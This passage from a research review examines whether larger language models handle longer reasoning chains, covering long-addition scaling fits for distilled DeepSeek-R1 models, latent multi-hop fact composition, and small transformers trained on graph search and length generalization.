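On very long bracket strings, the larger models are right about half the time, as they would be by guessing. The smaller ones score near zero because they often fail to give any answer. When the fit uses one floor for all the models, this gap produces a larger ν for the larger models. For the 70-billion-parameter model on brackets, ν is 362 with a shared floor and 34 with its own. With separate floors, ν is 27, 42, 39, 45 and 34 from the smallest to the largest model, and shows no clear trend.

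At this temperature, the better-supported analysis of the brackets task gives a result close to scale invariance. Larger models gave answers more often, but they did not stay reliable on noticeably longer strings. Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models can solve larger instances of all four tasks, since the central estimate of β is positive every time. For brackets and parity, this is weak evidence. The results at the other two temperatures support their conclusion somewhat better, with estimates of 0.26 and 0.28 for brackets and 0.34 and 0.31 for parity, but the intervals around three of these four estimates start at or barely above zero, and the fourth starts below it.

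The index results are erratic. The 14-billion-parameter model has a ν of 615, more than double the 287 of the 32-billion-parameter model. Values above 500 lie beyond the longest list in the test, so they depend on the assumed curve continuing past that length.

### Larger models do not write less

A larger model might do more of the work internally and so need fewer written steps. To test this, Laber and colleagues fitted the average length of correct answers as a multiple of a power of *n* and checked whether the multiplier fell as models grew. They found no strong evidence that it did. For sums of about 118 numbers (the geometric mean of the sizes tested), the fitted length is roughly 21,000 tokens for the smallest model and 3,400, 11,700, 4,500 and 9,000 for the others, in increasing order of model size.

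The 70-billion-parameter model writes more than the 7-billion-parameter one and lasts over five times as long before failing, but the 32-billion-parameter model writes less than half as much as the 14-billion one and still outlasts it. Longer answers therefore cannot be the general explanation for the benefit of size, and fewer errors per step seems a better one.

The token counts also cast doubt on the idea that models write one step per number. Across tasks and sizes, doubling *n* lengthens a correct answer by only about 33% to 85%, so models write less per item on longer lists. Laber and colleagues suggest that a model may add several numbers at once without writing each step. Another possible reason is that they counted only correct answers, and on long lists shorter attempts may have been more likely to be correct.

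### Two addition tests with opposite results

The nine-dimension study by Patil and colleagues tests sums of products, nearly the same task as Laber and colleagues', but its seven models of very different sizes all scored 100% at K = 12 and 0% at K = 30. Laber and colleagues' fitted law, assuming perfect accuracy at the start and a floor of zero, gives their smallest model 63% on 12 numbers and 32% on 30, and their largest 97% and 92%. At length 30, their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, would therefore beat Qwen3 235B, which solved no problems of that length.

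The multiplications cannot easily explain this. They add one single-digit product per item, which at worst should double the chances of an error and so halve ν. Every model would then fail sooner, but the larger ones would still fail later than the smaller ones. In other respects the distilled models had the harder test, since they had to add numbers up to 100 and get the total exactly right, while Patil and colleagues accepted answers within 0.5%.

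Errors that become more frequent with length could account for part of the cliff. Hou and colleagues used a curve in which the error rate per step grows by a constant factor with each unit of length, and the largest factor they found was 1.10. With that factor, a model that scored 90% at K = 12 would still score about 23% at K = 30. To explain the whole cliff this way, the error rates of all seven models would have to rise more steeply than any in Hou and colleagues' data, and at about the same length.

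The two studies differ more in how the models worked. The distilled models wrote thousands of tokens per answer and had room for 75,000. At least six of the seven models in the other study were not reasoning models, and Patil and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), says this setting makes long reasoning outputs repeat themselves more often. A model of any size that gets stuck in a loop never reaches its answer line, though it is only a guess that this happened here.

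The measurements also differ, since Patil and colleagues seem to have used only a handful of problems at some levels. However, Laber and colleagues tested no sums of between 10 and 50 numbers, so they did not directly observe the range in which accuracy on products collapses. Each of the seven models also came from a different developer, so training differences could have hidden an effect of size.

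In Patil and colleagues' tests of plain addition, most of the seven models failed by the time lists reached 101 numbers, but Qwen3 235B still got some lists of 251 right. So the two studies agree that a much larger model can handle longer lists in plain addition, and they conflict only on the sum of products. Some feature of the sum-of-products test, such as the possible cap on answer length, therefore seems a likelier cause of the conflict than a limit built into transformers. Running that test on the five distilled models with Laber and colleagues' settings would be an easy way to check.

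### How far the result reaches

The five models have the same teacher but were built from different base models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models began as Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models began as the general Qwen2.5, and the 70-billion-parameter model began as Llama 3.3. For addition, ν rises most steeply between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the base changes from the mathematical to the general version. Measured between those two models alone, β would be 0.97.

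Comparing models with the same kind of base gives a cleaner estimate of β. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, ν rises from 26 to 67, which gives a β of about 0.60. From 14 to 32 billion, it rises from 131 to 212, which gives 0.58. Both estimates are rough because each rests on only two models, but they suggest that the change of base slightly inflates the headline β and does not create the trend.

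Other comparisons within model families also find that larger models fail later, though the rate varies. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept a running total correctly for more turns in both the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (4 to 27 billion). They declined to fit a scaling law to so few sizes, but saw no sign of diminishing returns. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a slower rate. Its measure of the depth at which reasoning fails rises from 20 to 28 when the width of a Llama model doubles. Doubling the width alone roughly quadruples the parameters, so β would be about 0.24, or less if the wider model also has more layers.

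All five distilled models are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are equal and the study cannot show which one matters. Testing DeepSeek-R1 itself would help, since only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. The fitted law predicts a ν of about 1,700 for addition if total size matters, but R1 should do little better than the 32-billion-parameter model if active size does.

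Distillation may have shaped the limits. DeepSeek trained the students on texts of at most 32,768 tokens, so any longer answer exceeded what they had seen in fine-tuning. Laber and colleagues mention difficulty writing chains of thought longer than those in training as one thing that might limit gains from size. A short program could also solve each of the four tasks, and none requires the model to find a method, so a power law that holds for adding numbers may not hold for writing a proof or a large piece of software.

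The strongest models are also missing. Sinha and colleagues measured how many lookups and additions a model can do in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On Laber and colleagues' fitted curve, the distilled 70-billion-parameter model falls to 80% accuracy at about 81 numbers. If errors compound at a constant rate, GPT-5 makes one error in roughly 10,000 steps, compared with one in about 360 for the distilled model. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of that difference came from parameters and how much from training.

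## Do larger models reason further in a single pass?

The distilled models in Laber and colleagues' study wrote thousands of tokens for each sum, so their results show little about how much a network can work out within its layers before it writes anything. The usual test of this is a question that chains facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing it takes two hops, from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and from him to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that does not appear in the question.

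A model that answers without written steps must identify Stevie Wonder in one layer and look up his mother in a later one. If depth limits this kind of reasoning, models with more layers should complete more hops, and parameters added in other ways should help less.

### Right answers without two lookups

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making two lookups. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, and that year's Games were in Los Angeles. But a model could also answer "United States" because texts about Johansson often mention the country, or because it is a likely answer to any question about Olympic hosts. It could also have memorized the combined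 fact from a page that states it. Larger models memorize more, so they would improve on a test that doesn't rule out these shortcuts even if they were no better at combining facts.

Such shortcuts are common. Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found that, for 85% of the questions in an earlier benchmark, Compositional Celebrities, the person and the answer appeared in the same document. For their own test, they kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped any question that a model still answered correctly with the person's name removed. Models scored about three times as high on a similar set built without these precautions.

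Results from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that ordinary questions can be quite misleading about how many reasoning steps a model performs. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports results on MQuAKE, a benchmark of real-world facts with chains of up to four hops. Among questions for which Llama 3 8B knew every separate fact, it answered 59% of those with two hops and 41% of those with four. Yet far stronger models are near chance on four hops when the chain joins unrelated facts from memory, so Llama 3 8B is probably not making four lookups in a row.

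### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues proposed measuring how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers both of the underlying one-hop questions correctly. This rate, which they called the compositionality gap, excludes questions for which the model lacks the facts. In GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters, the gap did not shrink with size, because one-hop accuracy improved faster than two-hop accuracy.

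A larger model can answer more questions correctly even if the gap stays constant. With a gap of 40%, a model correctly answers 60% of the questions for which it knows both facts. If it knows both facts for half of all questions, it answers 30% of them correctly, and if it knows both for 90%, it answers 54%. All of that gain comes from knowing more facts. However, the extra facts that a larger model knows are probably obscure, so its gap is measured on harder questions, which could hide a real improvement in combining facts.

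Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop inside three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test for the first hop, they compared prompts about the singer of "Superstition" with prompts about, for example, the singer of "Thriller". They checked whether the network's internal vector at the end of the phrase pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder's name for the "Superstition" prompts. In the best layer, it did in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest, where chance is 50%.

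For the second hop, they nudged the vector further towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases as model size increased, so the second hop, unlike the first, did not become more reliable.

These measures are indirect because they record the direction of a change and not whether the answer was right. They also look at one layer at a time, so they could miss a second hop spread over several layers. But LLaMA-2 70B has 80 layers and the 7-billion-parameter model has 32, so if depth were all that was missing, we would expect some improvement in the second hop.

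Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, did find a gap that shrinks as models grow. They gave models ten worked examples of a task and then a new input. In four tasks, the answer was the birth year of a book's author, the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the capital of the country that contains a park, or twice the sum of a number and 100. Averaged over these tasks, the gap fell from 72% in Llama 3's 1-billion-parameter model to 39% in its 405-billion one, and from 74% in OLMo 2's 1-billion model to 49% in its 32-billion one.

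The gap shrinks less as models get larger, and it did not shrink at all between Llama 3's 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, although the larger has 126 layers and the smaller has 80. The larger model was an instruction-tuned version, so the two may differ in more than size. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not filter out shortcuts, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect memorized answers.

They also found that a model does not always use two steps to answer a two-step question. When Llama 3 3B answered antonym questions correctly, its middle layers usually contained a readable trace of the antonym before the Spanish word appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director. Here the model seems to map the film almost directly to the year. This direct route was more common on tasks where a single fixed shift moves the input's vector close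 to the answer's vector. A larger model could therefore close the gap by learning more direct routes, without being able to do more steps in sequence.

Scores are much lower on the test with shortcuts removed. On questions for which each model knew both facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly and GPT-4o 7.6%. These averages mostly reflect questions whose bridge is a year, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. The two models scored 6.7% and 5.7% on those. They scored 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge was a country, though there were only 166 such questions.

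In every family that Yang and colleagues compared, the larger model did better than the smaller one, but they call the improvement marginal. GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. However, GPT-4o scored only 7.6% in a single pass, so a lead of 6.7 points is nearly its whole score. The 6.7 and 7.6 figures come from different subsets of the questions, but if they are roughly comparable, GPT-4o mini answers almost none correctly and GPT-4o is several times better. Written steps matter far more than size, since GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out the bridge.

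### Facts taught after pretraining

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", an invented city. The training data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243.

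All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they performed at chance when they didn't. GPT-4o did no better than the smaller models without written steps, which is evidence that greater size doesn't fix the problem. The comparison is weak, however, since GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini with written steps, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts less well to the larger model.

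The failure partly disappeared when only one of the two facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps. If it could answer only when it knew the second fact, it combined the facts successfully about 30% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this because the people were fictional, so even a model of this size can do some two-hop reasoning in a single pass.

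### Longer chains in newer models

The best models of late 2025 could combine facts that no text is likely to have connected. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" takes two hops, because the model must first recall that the atomic number is 37. Asking for the day of the month on which that winner was born adds a third. Always giving the most common answer to such questions would score below 5%. Opus 4.5 gets 97% of them right when it writes out its reasoning, and it gets nearly every hop right when asked about it separately. When it fails to answer immediately, then, the problem is combining the facts.

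Without writing out steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions, the latter no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did much better, particularly when the question was followed by filler tokens that carried no content (in this case, a count from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
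|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions. If each extra hop succeeded at a fixed rate, Gemini's 60% on two hops would imply 36% on three, close to the observed 34%, and about 22% on four. Its four-hop accuracy was well below that, as we would expect if successive lookups used up the available layers. But the four-hop questions also tend to rely on awkward facts, such as the day of the month on which an actor was born, so the extra hop may not be the only difficulty.

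Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is cheaper and may be smaller, so size could explain the difference, but Anthropic has not published the size of either model.

Filler adds positions at which the layers can work, for instance by attempting the same lookup several times. It does not make the network deeper, because the network processes the extra tokens in parallel and information still passes through each layer only once on its way to the answer. The gain from filler therefore suggests that having too few layers is not the whole problem.

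Repeating the question helps about as much as adding filler. In the Nobel question, the part to be solved last comes first. Attention only covers earlier text, so a second copy may help by letting the network process that part with the whole question already available. Filler might help by signalling that the user expects a correct answer, but changing how the prompt described the filler barely changed Opus 4.5's score on mathematics problems.

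The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The test instead supplied the start of the model's answer through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. If OpenRouter sometimes left out the reasoning, Gemini may have written out steps before some of its answers. This seems unlikely, since replies were limited to 20 tokens and Gemini was still near chance on four-hop questions.

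The choice of facts also affects scores. On two-hop questions built from better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A difference of a few points between models on one question set is therefore weak evidence about their ability to reason.

Opus 4.5 can make four lookups in sequence when it does not need to recall the facts. When the prompt included tables of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the question, it correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and over 75% of four-hop questions. It evidently has enough layers for four dependent steps of matching text. Recalling a fact from memory may need more layers than looking it up in a table, or it may fail for some reason unrelated to depth.

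Models did better at adding the answers to several independent questions than at chaining the same number of lookups. When Gemini 3 Pro added six facts, with filler, its total was within 10 of the correct one about 75% of the time, although the typical total was nearly 300. This is expected if a network can recall many facts in the same layers but must do dependent lookups in different layers.

### Training the same design at three sizes

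The models in that comparison differ in much more than size. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed most of the other differences by training 64 models of 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters from scratch. Some were standard transformers, with or without added Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. The rest were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. Nearly all were trained on 1 trillion tokens of the same text, and transformers of a given size received the same data in the same order.

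The two-hop test put the facts in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall them. Three sentences gave three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three more each matched another person to one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years would score 33%.

Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than chance (33%). They scored about 50%, which is what a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Every other model scored within five points of chance, even though all of them could report a directly stated birth year almost perfectly. Most of the 8-billion-parameter models' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

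This is some evidence that size helps, since the 3-billion-parameter transformers were trained on the same data and stayed near chance. But going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the depth only from 26 to 32 layers and the width from 3,072 to 4,096, so it is unclear which change mattered. The ability is also fragile. The reported scores are the best of two or three runs at different learning rates, which slightly inflates them.

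Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the two-hop task, but predicts that a run just large enough for two hops would still fail at three. Gemini 3 Pro's partial success at three hops is consistent with this, because the model is presumably far larger than two hops require. If the prediction is right, the number of hops would rise with scale, but each extra hop would need a larger run. Allen-Zhu estimates that one run at 8 billion parameters costs about $100,000, so few researchers will be able to test this by training larger models from scratch.

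Much smaller networks can learn multi-hop retrieval when their training data contains many examples of it. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu, transformers of under 100 million parameters with Canon layers soon reached near-perfect accuracy on a synthetic multi-hop task. Since networks that small can learn the procedure, the 8-billion-parameter models were probably limited more by a lack of suitable training examples than by capacity. Allen-Zhu draws a similar conclusion and recommends adding simple multi-hop examples to pretraining data early.

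### From hops to minutes

Hops are a narrow measure, so some researchers have instead measured a model's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can do, when it writes no steps. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied the evaluation group METR's method to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every nine months.

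The human times in this estimate came from Opus 4.5 itself, which estimated how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need for each problem. If its guesses are all off by the same factor, the horizon in minutes changes but the doubling time does not. A more serious problem is that solving time doesn't measure the number of dependent steps. A problem that takes a person three minutes may consist of several calculations that a network can do in parallel, or may require a formula that a larger model has memorized. The horizon can therefore grow even if the number of dependent steps a model can carry out does not.

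Trends like this do not show what made the models better, because parameters, layers and training compute usually grow together from one release to the next. Comparing how much layers and parameters grow per doubling of the horizon can also mislead. Between Llama 3's 8- and 405-billion-parameter models, for example, any improvement comes with a much smaller increase in layers than in parameters because Meta scaled the models that way. This does not show that adding layers is a more effective use of parameters.

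The sizes of the leading proprietary models are also uncertain. Outside estimates based on price or benchmark scores could produce part of the correlation by themselves, because they would count a model that scores well as large.

### Facts stored in layers already passed

One explanation for failures on two-hop questions is that the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. Language models seem to store each fact mostly in the feed-forward blocks of a few neighbouring layers. If "the performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon" is in layer 20 and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" is in layer 10, the network finds Lennon only after it has passed layer 10, so it can't use that layer to find his spouse.

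*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that they usually identified the bridge entity in their early layers. When the researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the models could use those layers again, the models answered more multi-hop questions correctly. Looped models, which run some layers more than once, would reuse layers in this way as part of their normal operation.

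Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were stored at random layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time. Three would be in order one time in six, and four one time in 24. These odds don't depend on the number of layers, so on this account a deeper network would do no better unless it also stored facts in more than one place. With two copies of each fact at random depths, a two-hop lookup fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six. More parameters could therefore help by making room for extra copies, even without added depth.

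However, this cannot be the only cause. If the order were random, models could still answer half of the questions, but Balesni and colleagues' models were at chance on invented facts. The researchers also tried to fix the order in Llama 3 8B by teaching the first fact of each chain to the early layers and the second to later ones, but two-hop accuracy remained at chance. Nor can the order explain why most of Allen-Zhu's transformers failed when every fact was in the prompt, since attention can fetch facts from the prompt at any layer.

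Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how the network represents the bridge. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce Hay as an output, but the second lookup needs Hay as an input, and the same vector may not work for both. They added a training signal to strengthen the bridge inside the network, but this did not carry over to new questions. Written steps avoid the mismatch because the name re-enters the network as an ordinary token.

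Liu and colleagues question whether the network works through the hops in order. In Llama 3 8B, on four-hop questions that it answered correctly, they could read the final answer at the last position from about layer 4 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject's position only from about layer 6. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers choose among them. This would weaken the argument that hops have to fit into successive layers, but the reversal may also come from a shortcut, since MQuAKE's facts are real and often related.

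### Facts never combined in training

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that a model cannot combine facts about people unless those people appeared in combined statements during pretraining. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, employer, friend and enemy. For some of the people, the training text also contained statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The rest appeared only in plain biographies.

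A 124-million-parameter model answered up to 76% of new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in the combined statements. Its accuracy for other people never exceeded 2% under any of the nine training formats, although in most formats it still recalled the great majority of the separate facts. Statements that left out the bridge worked much better than statements that named it, probably because the test questions left it out too. Karmim and colleagues also trained versions with 354 and 774 million parameters, but two-hop accuracy for people absent from the combined statements stayed at 1%. The three models are standard GPT-2 designs with 12, 24 and 36 layers, so the extra depth did not help either.

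Karmim and colleagues conclude that no number of parameters can make up for a missing training signal. They tested only a sixfold range of model sizes, all far smaller than the models that can chain real facts, but their explanation fits several of the other results. Texts about a country regularly mention its capital, currency and anthem together with its people and places, whereas few texts connect a person to the Nobel laureate of their birth year. That could be why models do so much better when the bridge is a country.

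The explanation also helps account for the results with invented facts, provided that exposure matters mainly for the second fact. Llama 3 8B could combine a fictional person's favourite language with what it already knew about that language, although it had never seen that person in a combined statement. It had presumably seen the language in many such statements. Karmim and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether exposure matters for the first fact or the second, because the friends and enemies of unexposed people were also unexposed.

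Allen-Zhu's 3- and 8-billion-parameter transformers reached different numbers of hops after training on the same text, so exposure is not all that matters. Their facts were in the prompt, though, where models generally combine them more easily. A larger network may need fewer examples to learn to combine facts, so size and exposure could partly substitute for one another.

Longer chains seem to require many more examples. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2% even for the people in combined statements, so learning two hops did not teach the models a third. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that models can learn chains of *k* hops in a single pass but that the training data they need grows exponentially with *k*. If the same is true of ordinary text, which joins two facts far more often than four, larger models trained on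 more of it would be slow to learn longer chains.

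## Does size help when a transformer is trained on one algorithmic task?

A language model that fails to chain facts may have too few parameters, or it may have been trained on too few texts that combine facts. Ordinary training text makes it hard to tell which. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training a small transformer from scratch on a single algorithmic task. A program generates as many examples as the training needs, and the researchers choose which ones the model is trained on. They can change only the model's size or only the size of the problems, and repeat each run from different random starting weights. The drawback is that such models are tiny and have been trained on nothing else.

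### Teaching a network to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used graphs made of points (vertices) joined by one-way links, with no loops. The input lists the links in random order, followed by a start and a goal, and the model must name the next vertex on a path to the goal in a single pass. If the links are 8→4, 4→1, 8→3 and 3→6, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, then the right answer is 3, because 4 leads only to a dead end at 1. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. The lookahead in this example is two.

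Graphs made by adding links at random nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, and almost never one above six. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built a set of "balanced" graphs in which every lookahead appeared equally often. They started each graph with a path of the desired length from start to goal, added false branches at least as long, and then attached more vertices and links so that the model could not get the answer from clues such as how many links a vertex has.

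They trained six-layer models on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The model trained only on random graphs scored at least 93% on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to four, but 26% at five. The model trained on balanced graphs scored at least 96% at every lookahead up to 20, the largest that fits in 41 vertices. A third model, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of 12 or less, scored 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, but 67% at 16 and 49% at 20. A graph with a lookahead of 20 has room for only two branches, so guessing would score about 50%. All three models had the same architecture, so their different failure points came from the training examples.

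Saparov and colleagues then looked for the procedure that the successful models had learned. They altered individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, and altered parts of the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. They found that the models search from every vertex at once. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges sets. If the set for vertex 1 contains 3 and the set for vertex 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for vertex 1.

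This path-merging procedure accounted for 92% to 99% of the examples tested in the model trained on all the balanced graphs, and at most 5% in an untrained network. Each layer can double the size of a set, so six layers could in principle cover 64 vertices, more than any of the graphs contained. But only 69% to 86% of the merges joined the largest sets available. Training never required larger merges, which is probably why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads slightly longer than that.

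### Larger graphs and wider networks

Saparov and colleagues next varied the graph and the model separately. First they fixed the model at eight layers and raised the maximum graph size from 9 vertices to 49, training from 14 random starts at each size. A run counted as a success if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training examples. The share of runs that had succeeded after 236 million examples fell to nearly zero at the largest graph sizes.

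In the second set of runs, Saparov and colleagues fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters (excluding those that encode the input), four times each. Larger models sooner reached a plateau where they had learned part of the task, but the further training they needed to solve it fully had no visible relation to their size. A design closer to current language models, with 2.2 to 60.4 million parameters, gave the same result. Saparov and colleagues conclude that more parameters will not produce robust search, and that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training.

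The six-layer model that was nearly perfect on 41 vertices came from the same study, but it had seen almost four times as many examples, in batches of 1,024 where the scaling runs used 256. The first set of runs therefore does not show that transformers cannot learn larger graphs. It shows a limit of learnability, because larger graphs made success rarer for a fixed amount of training and required more training to reach it.

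The second set of runs is also too narrow to support the full conclusion. Saparov and colleagues made these models wider, but path-merging reaches farther when a model has more layers. Eight layers can in principle cover 256 vertices, so more were not necessary, but a deeper network might have learned the procedure more easily. They also compared model sizes at only one graph size. To find out whether larger models can handle larger graphs before failing, they would have needed to increase the graph size until each model failed and compare the sizes at which that happened.

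Written search steps helped only partly. In one version of the task, the model received the graph and a correct record of a depth-first search so far (a search that follows one branch to its end before backing up) and had to name the next vertex. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but the models still had more trouble as graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, models with 0.4 to 47.2 million parameters all had difficulty with the task. The larger models learned it from fewer examples, but each example required so much more computation that they used more computation in total. Size therefore helped if examples were scarcer than computation.

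The second version split each step into choosing a visited vertex that still had unexplored links and then naming one of its unvisited neighbours. Models chose the vertex well but did poorly at naming the neighbour on large graphs, and increasing their size from 3.2 to 40.3 million parameters did not help. Naming the neighbour requires finding a link from the chosen vertex and checking that the vertex at the other end is not on the visited list. This involves no lookahead, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the difficulty of search.

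The layout of the training examples also affected written search. A seven-layer model got 15% right when the next step required backing up past 15 vertices. The same design got 87% right when Saparov and colleagues trained it with blank tokens inserted at random places in the record.

### Which graphs benefit from a larger model

In those experiments, every problem came with a new graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, instead trained each model on one fixed graph, which the model had to store in its weights, much as a language model stores facts. The input was two vertices, and the model had to predict whether a path led from the first to the second. The models had four layers, and the size of each vertex's vector varied from 32 to 1,024 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the largest model had about 27 million parameters.

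Size helped on grid graphs, where each vertex is a point on a grid and each link leads one step up or to the right. A path from one vertex to another exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so a model that works out the coordinates can tell whether a path exists for any pair. On a 10-by-10 grid, wider models made smaller errors on unseen pairs, and accuracy approached 100%.

On a graph of 100 vertices split into 10 separate chains, wider models fitted the training pairs almost perfectly but did no better on unseen pairs, and their test loss (a measure of error that also penalizes misplaced confidence) rose. With 10 chains and a fixed model, test accuracy improved as the graph grew, from about 60% at 50 vertices to 80% at 100 and close to 100% from 200 upwards. The two lower scores are poor, since always answering "no" would be right at least two thirds of the time.

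Grids with more dimensions and graphs with more chains showed the same pattern. Quadrupling the vertices from 100 to 400 clearly raised accuracy, but quadrupling the width of the vertex vectors had little effect.

Under Roy and Saparov's own definition of a grid graph, two coordinates are enough to show which vertices are connected in any number of chains. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, A, B and C can go at (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), and D, E and F at (3,−3), (4,−2) and (5,−1). Moving forward along a chain raises both coordinates, while moving between chains always raises one and lowers the other. The same pattern extends to further chains. This contradicts their suggestion that chains are hard because no simple low-dimensional arrangement of the vertices reveals which are connected, since this arrangement has no more dimensions than the grid that the models learned easily.

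A shortage of examples seems a better explanation, and Roy and Saparov also point to it when they discuss graph size. A fixed graph contains a fixed number of connected pairs, so the data in this experiment are limited. The 10-by-10 grid has 2,925 such pairs. Ten chains of five vertices have 100, up to 40 of which go to the test set, while ten chains of 10 have 450 and ten chains of 80 have 31,600. When there are few pairs, a wider network can memorize the training pairs without finding an arrangement that also covers the test pairs.

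### Problems longer than those in training

Earlier studies tested length generalization, which is harder. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 12 tasks, six of them algorithmic. For addition, they trained on numbers with up to eight digits and tested on numbers with nine or ten digits. For reversing a sequence, they trained on up to 16 digits and tested on 17 or more.

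The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct for three of the six model sizes. On the algorithmic tasks, these models have about 0.24, 0.48 and 2.8 million parameters.

| Task | 2 narrow layers | 4 narrow layers | 6 wide layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Addition with negative numbers | 79 | 84 | 67 |
| Reversing a sequence | 54 | 68 | 42 |
| Repeating a sequence twice | 28 | 57 | 29 |
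| Pairing every item of two lists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do two lists share an item? | 53 | 50 | 25 |
| String-editing commands, longer than in training | 34 | 50 | 53 |
| String-editing commands, new combinations | 53 | 71 | 75 |

Size did not help on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the largest models often did worse than medium-sized ones. It did help with the string-editing commands, which resemble sentences in that a few operations combine in many ways. The differences between sizes on the reversing and repeating tasks are uncertain because scores varied widely between runs of the same model. Ontañón and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the larger models did better with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step), so the training settings probably caused some of the decline with size.

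Design changes had far larger effects than size. The smallest model scored 0.5% on addition when it encoded each token's absolute position in the input, and 98% when it encoded the distances between tokens. Reusing one set of weights for every layer raised the score of the model with six wide layers from 67% to 98% on addition with negative numbers, while cutting its parameters from 2.8 million to about 0.5 million.

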